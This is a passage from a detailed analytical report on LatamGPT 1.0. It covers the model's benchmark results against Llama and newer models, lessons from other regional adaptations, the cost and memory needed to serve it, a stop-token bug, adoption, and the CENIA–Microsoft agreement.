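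A quarter seems too many, because Araujo's set-up showed the model the format by including five worked examples with each MMLU-ProX question and eight with each maths problem. But worked examples can also lower scores. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) reports that models based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored up to 30 points lower on some tasks when the prompt included examples, because their developers had designed them to answer without any. Latam-GPT is not a reasoning model, so the effect on it should be smaller. In August 2025 the Swallow Project stopped using worked examples for all instruction-tuned models on its public ranking, which now includes MMLU-ProX in Japanese.

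HeadQA is only weak evidence for the formatting explanation, because it hardly separates any of the models. It is the one general test on which LatamGPT matched Llama, and its scoring seems to use option probabilities, which would leave the model nothing to format. But Qwen3.6 beat Llama by 16 points on MMLU-ProX and by less than 2 on HeadQA, so a real 16-point loss in LatamGPT could also fail to show on HeadQA.

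Araujo could settle most of this by counting his saved outputs in which the software found no option, but he has not published that count.

### The age of the base model

LatamGPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct share a base model, so its age explains none of the gap between them.

Llama 3.1's age does matter for the gap between Latam-GPT and newer models. On MMLU-ProX, Gemma 4 leads Latam-GPT by 37 points and Meta's instruct version by 21. Qwen3.6 leads them by 32 and 16 points, respectively. Even a perfect adaptation of Llama 3.1 would therefore have been well behind both newer models. Both are much smaller than Llama, so their lead can't come from size and probably comes from two more years of progress in data and training methods.

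### What happened to other adaptations of Llama

Other teams have trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models further for a language or region and published more about the results. Latxa, a model for Basque, and Llama 3.3 Swallow started from an instruct version, while Llama 3.1 Swallow started from the same base model as Latam-GPT.

| Model | Starting point | Further training | Main gain | Effect on other abilities |
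|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, used four times, plus English instructions | Basque average from 67.6 to 76.5 | English MMLU from 78.2 to 77.0 |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 314 billion tokens | Japanese average from 60.1 to 62.9 | Programming tasks in Japanese down 14.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.1 70B base | About 200 billion tokens | Japanese average from 56.6 to 59.3 | English average from 67.5 to 68.9 |
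| LatamGPT 1.0 | Llama 3.1 70B base | 297 billion tokens | Not published | Not published |

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) tried 17 ways of adapting the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Basque before choosing one for the 70B Latxa model. They combined different starting points with Basque text, English instructions and Basque translations of those instructions. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the models' answers. With the same training data, models that started from Meta's instruct version did better than those that started from the base version, both in the speakers' comparisons and on standard tests.

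Sainz and colleagues also found an easy form of replay. They gave Meta's instruct model only the opening of a conversation, let it write both the user's request and the answer, and mixed a million of these English examples into the Basque text. Training on Basque text alone cut the 8B model's score on English maths problems from 87.2 to 68.4. With the English examples added, the score fell only to 81.2.

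The 70B model did even better, and its score on the English maths problems did not change. Its small drop on MMLU is three questions if the test had 270, as the percentages suggest. However, it lost 6 points on an English story-completion test, so the adaptation did worsen some of its English performance.

*Training Llama 3.3 Swallow* (Fujii, 2025) lists the model's training text by source. About 31% of the 314 billion tokens were English, code or maths, which served as replay. The model's score on Japanese general-knowledge questions rose by 16.2 points, and its maths score fell by only 0.8.

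Programming scores fell the most. Swallow LLM reports that the score on Japanese programming tasks at first dropped by more than 20 points, even though the team was already replaying code filtered for quality. The team reduced the loss to 14 points by improving the replayed text, using a language model to rewrite the code in a cleaner style. A fine-tuning stage that began with programming examples alone then recovered almost 10 of those points.

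Llama 3.1 Swallow is the closest match to LatamGPT, with the same base model and two-thirds as much new text. Its English scores rose during continued pretraining, so a 70B Llama can be trained on hundreds of billions of new tokens without a large drop in scores. On Japanese tests, the adapted base model scored 2.7 points above Meta's base model, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.6 points below Meta's instruct version. Swallow LLM traced this deficit to programming and concluded that its instruction tuning needed work.

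These results make it less likely that forgetting alone lowered LatamGPT's scores by 11 points or more. Across three generations of 70B models, the Swallow team's largest drop on English tests during continued pretraining was 2.7 points, even though English made up only a small part of the new text. Araujo, by contrast, tested LatamGPT in Spanish, which its corpus was meant to strengthen. However, CENIA saw a ten-point drop in at least one run, and nobody outside the project knows how much replay the final run had. Most likely, LatamGPT scores lower partly because it forgot something in continued pretraining, and at least as much because it missed most of the benefit of Meta's post-training.

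The second problem is also easier to fix. CENIA could have started from the instruct version, as the Basque team did, though this is no guarantee. When the Swallow team tried it with an 8B model, the English average rose by only one point and was still five points below Meta's. CENIA could also keep the base model as its starting point and add Meta's post-training afterwards by arithmetic:

new weights = adapted base + (Meta's instruct − Meta's base)

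The difference in brackets, often called a chat vector, is roughly what Meta's post-training did to each parameter. Adding it requires no training. Swallow LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024) describes an earlier 70B model that combined this method with fine-tuning and scored 78.8 on English MMLU, against 79.9 for Meta's instruct version. CENIA has all three sets of weights and could try this on LatamGPT in an afternoon.

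### Train a model or curate the data

The test results led Araujo to ask whether Latin America needs to train a model or should instead collect data that can improve any model. Besides retrieval, he suggests using the data for examples in prompts, for cheaper fine-tuning of newer models, and for a tool that AI agents could call to answer questions about the region.

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so the model loses nothing it learned in training. An institution can correct an error by editing a document, and it can use the same documents with a better model when one comes out.

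Retrieval did slightly better than further training in a direct comparison. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using a small library of articles and books. The model alone answered 39% of questions about the library correctly. Training on synthetic text made from the library raised that to 56%. Retrieval without any training reached 60%, and the two together reached 63%. The training needed about 350 times as much synthetic text as there was in the library.

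That experiment used a small collection, and the search nearly always found the right passage. Searching 150 million documents of uneven quality is harder. Retrieval also does little to improve how well a model handles regional vocabulary, and it may show users passages from books that libraries supplied only for training.

Latxa is the best evidence that training can teach regional knowledge. Its score on questions about Basque culture rose from 53.5 to 77.7, higher than the 74.8 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also gained almost 18 points on the English version of the same questions, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from reading Basque better. The training run used about 15 billion tokens, a twentieth of Latam-GPT's total. At the rate implied by Omar Florez's cost estimate for Latam-GPT, the run would have cost less than $20,000.

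LatamGPT's lead of 1.9 points over Meta's instruct version on CHOCLO looks small next to that. The tests differ, and a corpus about one small region can cover it far more densely than one about twenty countries, but the comparison supports Araujo's emphasis on data. CENIA might get more from a few billion well-chosen tokens, rewritten in several ways, than from 300 billion mixed ones. Similarly, in the Swallow team's experiments with an 8B model, adding question-and-answer versions of its best web pages to the pages themselves raised the score on Japanese general-knowledge questions from 59.9 to 65.3 with the same amount of training.

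CENIA's strongest argument for training a model is the expertise it builds. Araujo concedes that the project created real training capacity in the region, and the Swallow team's results show the value of such capacity. Continued pretraining lowered the English score of the team's Llama 2 70B model by 2.7 points and its Llama 3 70B model by 1.6, but raised that of its Llama 3.1 70B model by 1.5. Better base models may have helped, but the team had also run many small experiments to find the right mix of text, which a team can't learn by building a search index.

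The same record weakens the case for training at the size CENIA chose. The Swallow team did most of its experiments on 8B models, which take about a ninth as much compute per token to train. It has also applied its methods to newer models. In February 2026 the Swallow Project added Japanese versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 to its ranking, with separate entries for Qwen3 after continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Basque centre HiTZ also reused its own work to train a second Latxa 70B on a larger corpus. The new model scored 73.3 on official Basque language exams, up from 68.0.

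Both teams treated data curation and model training as one job. If CENIA did the same with Gemma 4 31B, one pass over its existing corpus would take 44% of the compute it used on Llama. The starting model would score 21 points higher than Meta's on MMLU-ProX. Retrieval could supply the rarer facts, most of which even LatamGPT gets wrong.

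## July to December 2026: running the model and paying for it

Anyone may download LatamGPT 1.0 for free, but few people own a machine that can run it. The model needs all of its 70.6 billion weights in fast memory to generate even one token. CENIA published the weights at 16 bits each, so they take up about 140 gigabytes. The model card, which also accompanies the copy at Hugging Face's *StudioRose95/aaaaaaaaaaaaa*, recommends using several high-memory chips.

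### Memory and chips

Quantization reduces the memory by storing each weight less precisely. At 8 bits per weight the model takes up about 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 35. The 35-gigabyte figure is a minimum. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, the software covers a wider range by dividing the weights into small groups and storing a scaling factor for each. If 32 weights share one 16-bit factor, that adds half a bit per weight, and the model needs about 40 gigabytes. The 3-bit files for another model of this size, Hugging Face's *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B-lorablated-GGUF*, show a similar overhead. They range from 29.3 to 31.9 gigabytes, while three bits per weight should come to 26.5.

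Compressing a model to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, while 4 bits reduces it more. There seem to be no published scores for a compressed LatamGPT. The uncompressed model leads Meta's instruct version by only 1.9 points on CHOCLO, so anyone who picks LatamGPT for its regional knowledge should check that the compressed version retains it.

A conversation needs memory too, for the keys and values of its earlier tokens. For each token, they take up

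80 layers × 8 heads × 2 (a key and a value) × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, some 60 pages, adds 10.7 gigabytes. Without grouped-query attention it would add 86 gigabytes, more than the 8-bit weights themselves.

| Precision | Weights | Weights and one 32,768-token conversation | H100 chips (80 GB) | H200 chips (141 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
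| 16-bit | 141 GB | 152 GB | 2, with little to spare | 2 |
| 8-bit | 71 GB | 81 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 4-bit | About 40 GB | About 50 GB | 1 | 1 |

A hobbyist with two 24-gigabyte graphics cards could run the 4-bit version if the conversations were shorter.

Cost depends mostly on how many people use a chip at once. Suppose 30 pupils are using a history tutor, each with a conversation of 4,000 tokens. Their conversations take up 39 gigabytes and fit on one H200 along with the 8-bit weights. For each new token, the chip reads the weights and the conversations from memory, about 110 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes 23 milliseconds. Each pupil can therefore get up to 44 tokens per second, compared with about 67 for a pupil working alone.

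At the $4 to $5 per chip-hour estimated earlier for training, a million tokens of answers would cost about a dollar with 30 pupils and $17 to $21 with one. Real systems are slower, but a busy server is still much cheaper per answer. Renting one H200 day and night costs $35,000 to $44,000 a year even if nobody uses it. A small ministry would probably do better with a hosting company that charges by use.

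### How long a text the model accepts

The hosting company Featherless limits LatamGPT 1.0 to 32,768 tokens, about a quarter of the 128,000 that Microsoft Azure lists for the base model. This is probably the company's own limit, because it lists the same number for an unrelated Llama 3.1 model from AlignmentResearch (2025). Hosts have good reason to set a limit, because a conversation that used the base model's full length would need about 43 gigabytes of memory.

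CENIA's model card gives no maximum input length. Further training does not change how much text the architecture can accept, but training mainly on short documents can make a model worse at using long ones. Anyone who plans to use LatamGPT on a 200-page court file should test it on such files first.

### The repeated "assistant"

The model card warns against changing the chat template, because doing so may lower the quality of the answers or make them end incorrectly. The template is a short piece of code that turns a conversation into a single text for the language model. In Llama 3's format, every turn starts with a header, where two special tokens enclose the speaker's role ("user" or "assistant"), and finishes with an end-of-turn token. The template adds an assistant header at the end of the text, and the model then writes its answer and an end-of-turn token.

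A language model keeps generating text until the software running it detects the end-of-turn token and stops it. If the software is set to stop at a different token, the model continues with the most likely text, which is another "assistant" header and another answer. Most programs hide special tokens, so the word "assistant" is the only visible part of each header.

In a discussion on LatamGPT's model page, users reported that the model repeats "assistant" in a loop when they send it requests from another program through an API. One user was active in the discussion around mid-June, according to their Hugging Face profile, and a member of the LatamGPT team's page posted there in late June.

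It is unclear whether CENIA fixed the bug. In late July the project's Hugging Face page still listed 8 June as the date of the model's last update, so the team had not uploaded a correction in the weeks after its member's post, unless the June update was the correction. The team may just have told users which setting to change.

Adding a missing stop signal is often enough to fix endless replies. In Hugging Face's *Not stopping after first generation*, users of Meta's Llama 3 fixed them by listing the end-of-turn token as a stop signal. The owner of another model based, like LatamGPT, on Llama 3.1 70B fixed the same problem by adding a small settings file, according to Hugging Face's *Endless generation*. *Troubleshooting inference*, a guide from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, lists a wrong chat template as the most common cause of endless or repeated output. None of this proves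 what caused the problem in LatamGPT, but a missing stop signal is the first thing to check.

A user of the other Llama 3.1 model found a cruder remedy: making the software stop at the word "assistant". This would cut off some English answers, but it should do little harm in Spanish or Portuguese, where the words are *asistente* and *assistente*. Either remedy also saves money, because a 100-token answer that runs on to a limit of 4,000 tokens produces 40 times as much text.

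### Where people can use it

Developers who have the hardware can download the weights from Hugging Face and run the model themselves. Others can send requests to Featherless, which runs an 8-bit version whose answers may differ slightly from those of the original.

LatamGPT 1.0 seems to have no official chatbot, although Intelligent CIO LATAM's *Issue 52* reported plans for a public one before the launch. CENIA did run a chat site, Copuchat, but its purpose was to gather data, and CENIA collected the questions for Trueque there. At the end of October, TeleSemana (2026) wrote that the project's new agreement with Microsoft did not yet amount to a finished application for companies or users.

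### Downloads, derived models and pilots

In late July, Hugging Face showed 891 downloads of the model over about a month, or roughly 30 a day, and 41 likes. The download count misses people who use the model through a hosting company, but it may include scripts that fetch the same files repeatedly. These numbers are not evidence of wide adoption.

Many people in the region already use AI. TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026) cites Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who used it in the second quarter of 2026: 24.0% in Chile, 20.2% in Brazil, 17.3% in Peru and 29.7% in Costa Rica, which was slightly above the Global North average of 28.8%. LatamGPT's weights came out only in the last five weeks of that quarter, so nearly all of these people must have been using other models.

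Few developers seem to have built on the weights. The copy with 13 downloads a month adds nothing to them. A smaller model that appeared in July, *latamgpt-1b-sft*, uses the project's name but doesn't use its weights. Its developer fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on Latin American instruction data, including questions and answers from the Ibero-American countries and Chilean conversations. With a billion parameters, it needs about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it can run on an ordinary laptop. It isn't evidence that people are using LatamGPT 1.0, but it suggests some demand for a regional model that people can afford to run.

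The most specific plan for public use is in education. CENIA and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, have agreed to make Latam-GPT available to education ministries, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO, CENIA partner to advance ethical AI in education across Latin America*. They also want it to be a key tool of UNESCO's new regional observatory on AI in education. The article does not name a ministry that has started using the model. Any ministry that uses it would have to add the safeguards the model card calls for.

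At the time of the launch, the Chilean company Digevo planned to use the model for customer service, and Microsoft and CENIA intend to develop case studies in education, public services and health. These announcements don't describe a working service with users. Some institutions may be testing the model privately, but by early December there were no published results from a classroom, clinic or government office.

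### The Microsoft agreement

TEKIOS and TeleSemana reported on 30 October that Microsoft and CENIA had signed a two-year memorandum of understanding. TeleSemana cited the press release, and TEKIOS used AI to summarise an article from the Chilean site Portal Innova. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, signed for the company. Álvaro Soto signed for CENIA as its executive director, so the signing probably came before Pablo Barceló took over.

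In the first phase, which lasts until February 2027, Microsoft is contributing $250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud-computing service. CENIA can use them for computing and the model's running costs. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a research group that works on social and humanitarian projects, will advise on CENIA's technical plan and join research projects with universities in the alliance.

The press release also says that the model already runs on Azure. CENIA trained it on Amazon's cloud, so it has moved between large providers at least once. This supports the view that the cloud provider is the easiest of the model's outside suppliers to replace. Neither article explains who uses the Azure copy. It could be for the team's own research, tests by partner institutions or an application that CENIA has not announced.

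Keeping one copy online would use only a small part of the credits. Running two H200s continuously for four months would cost $23,000 to $29,000 at the earlier rates. The full $250,000 would buy 50,000 to 62,500 chip-hours, enough to run about 20 chips over the same period. That could support a sizeable public service or many experiments.

Microsoft's credits would not cover a repeat of the continued pretraining, which would cost $356,000 to $445,000 at the same rates. They would cover training Gemma 4 31B on the same corpus, at $157,000 to $196,000, if Microsoft's terms allow CENIA to spend them on training and Azure's prices are similar. This is another reason to choose a smaller base model.

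Soto told the press that institutions can build on the model as well as use it: "That is what makes it regional infrastructure and not a product." The open weights support this claim, because an institution can move its copy to another provider when the credits run out. But infrastructure also needs money for maintenance, and neither article gives an amount for the period after February 2027. Four months of credits from a US company are useful, but they fall far short of the sustained investment that Brookings considers necessary.

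### Plans for the next version

TVR reported that the project's partners spoke at the February launch of wider access, new data and contributions from more countries. Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America* also reported plans to add Indigenous languages and to do further training during 2026 on the University of Tarapacá's supercomputer. That training has almost certainly been delayed, since the computing centre still seemed unfinished in December.

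Barceló also plans another version of the model, but it had not appeared by early December. Indigenous languages would be the hardest addition. CENIA would have to find enough text and decide whether to keep a tokenizer that breaks Quechua and Mapudungun words into many pieces. If a sentence takes three times as many tokens in Quechua as in Spanish, its keys and values take up three times the memory, and the model takes about three times as long to generate it.
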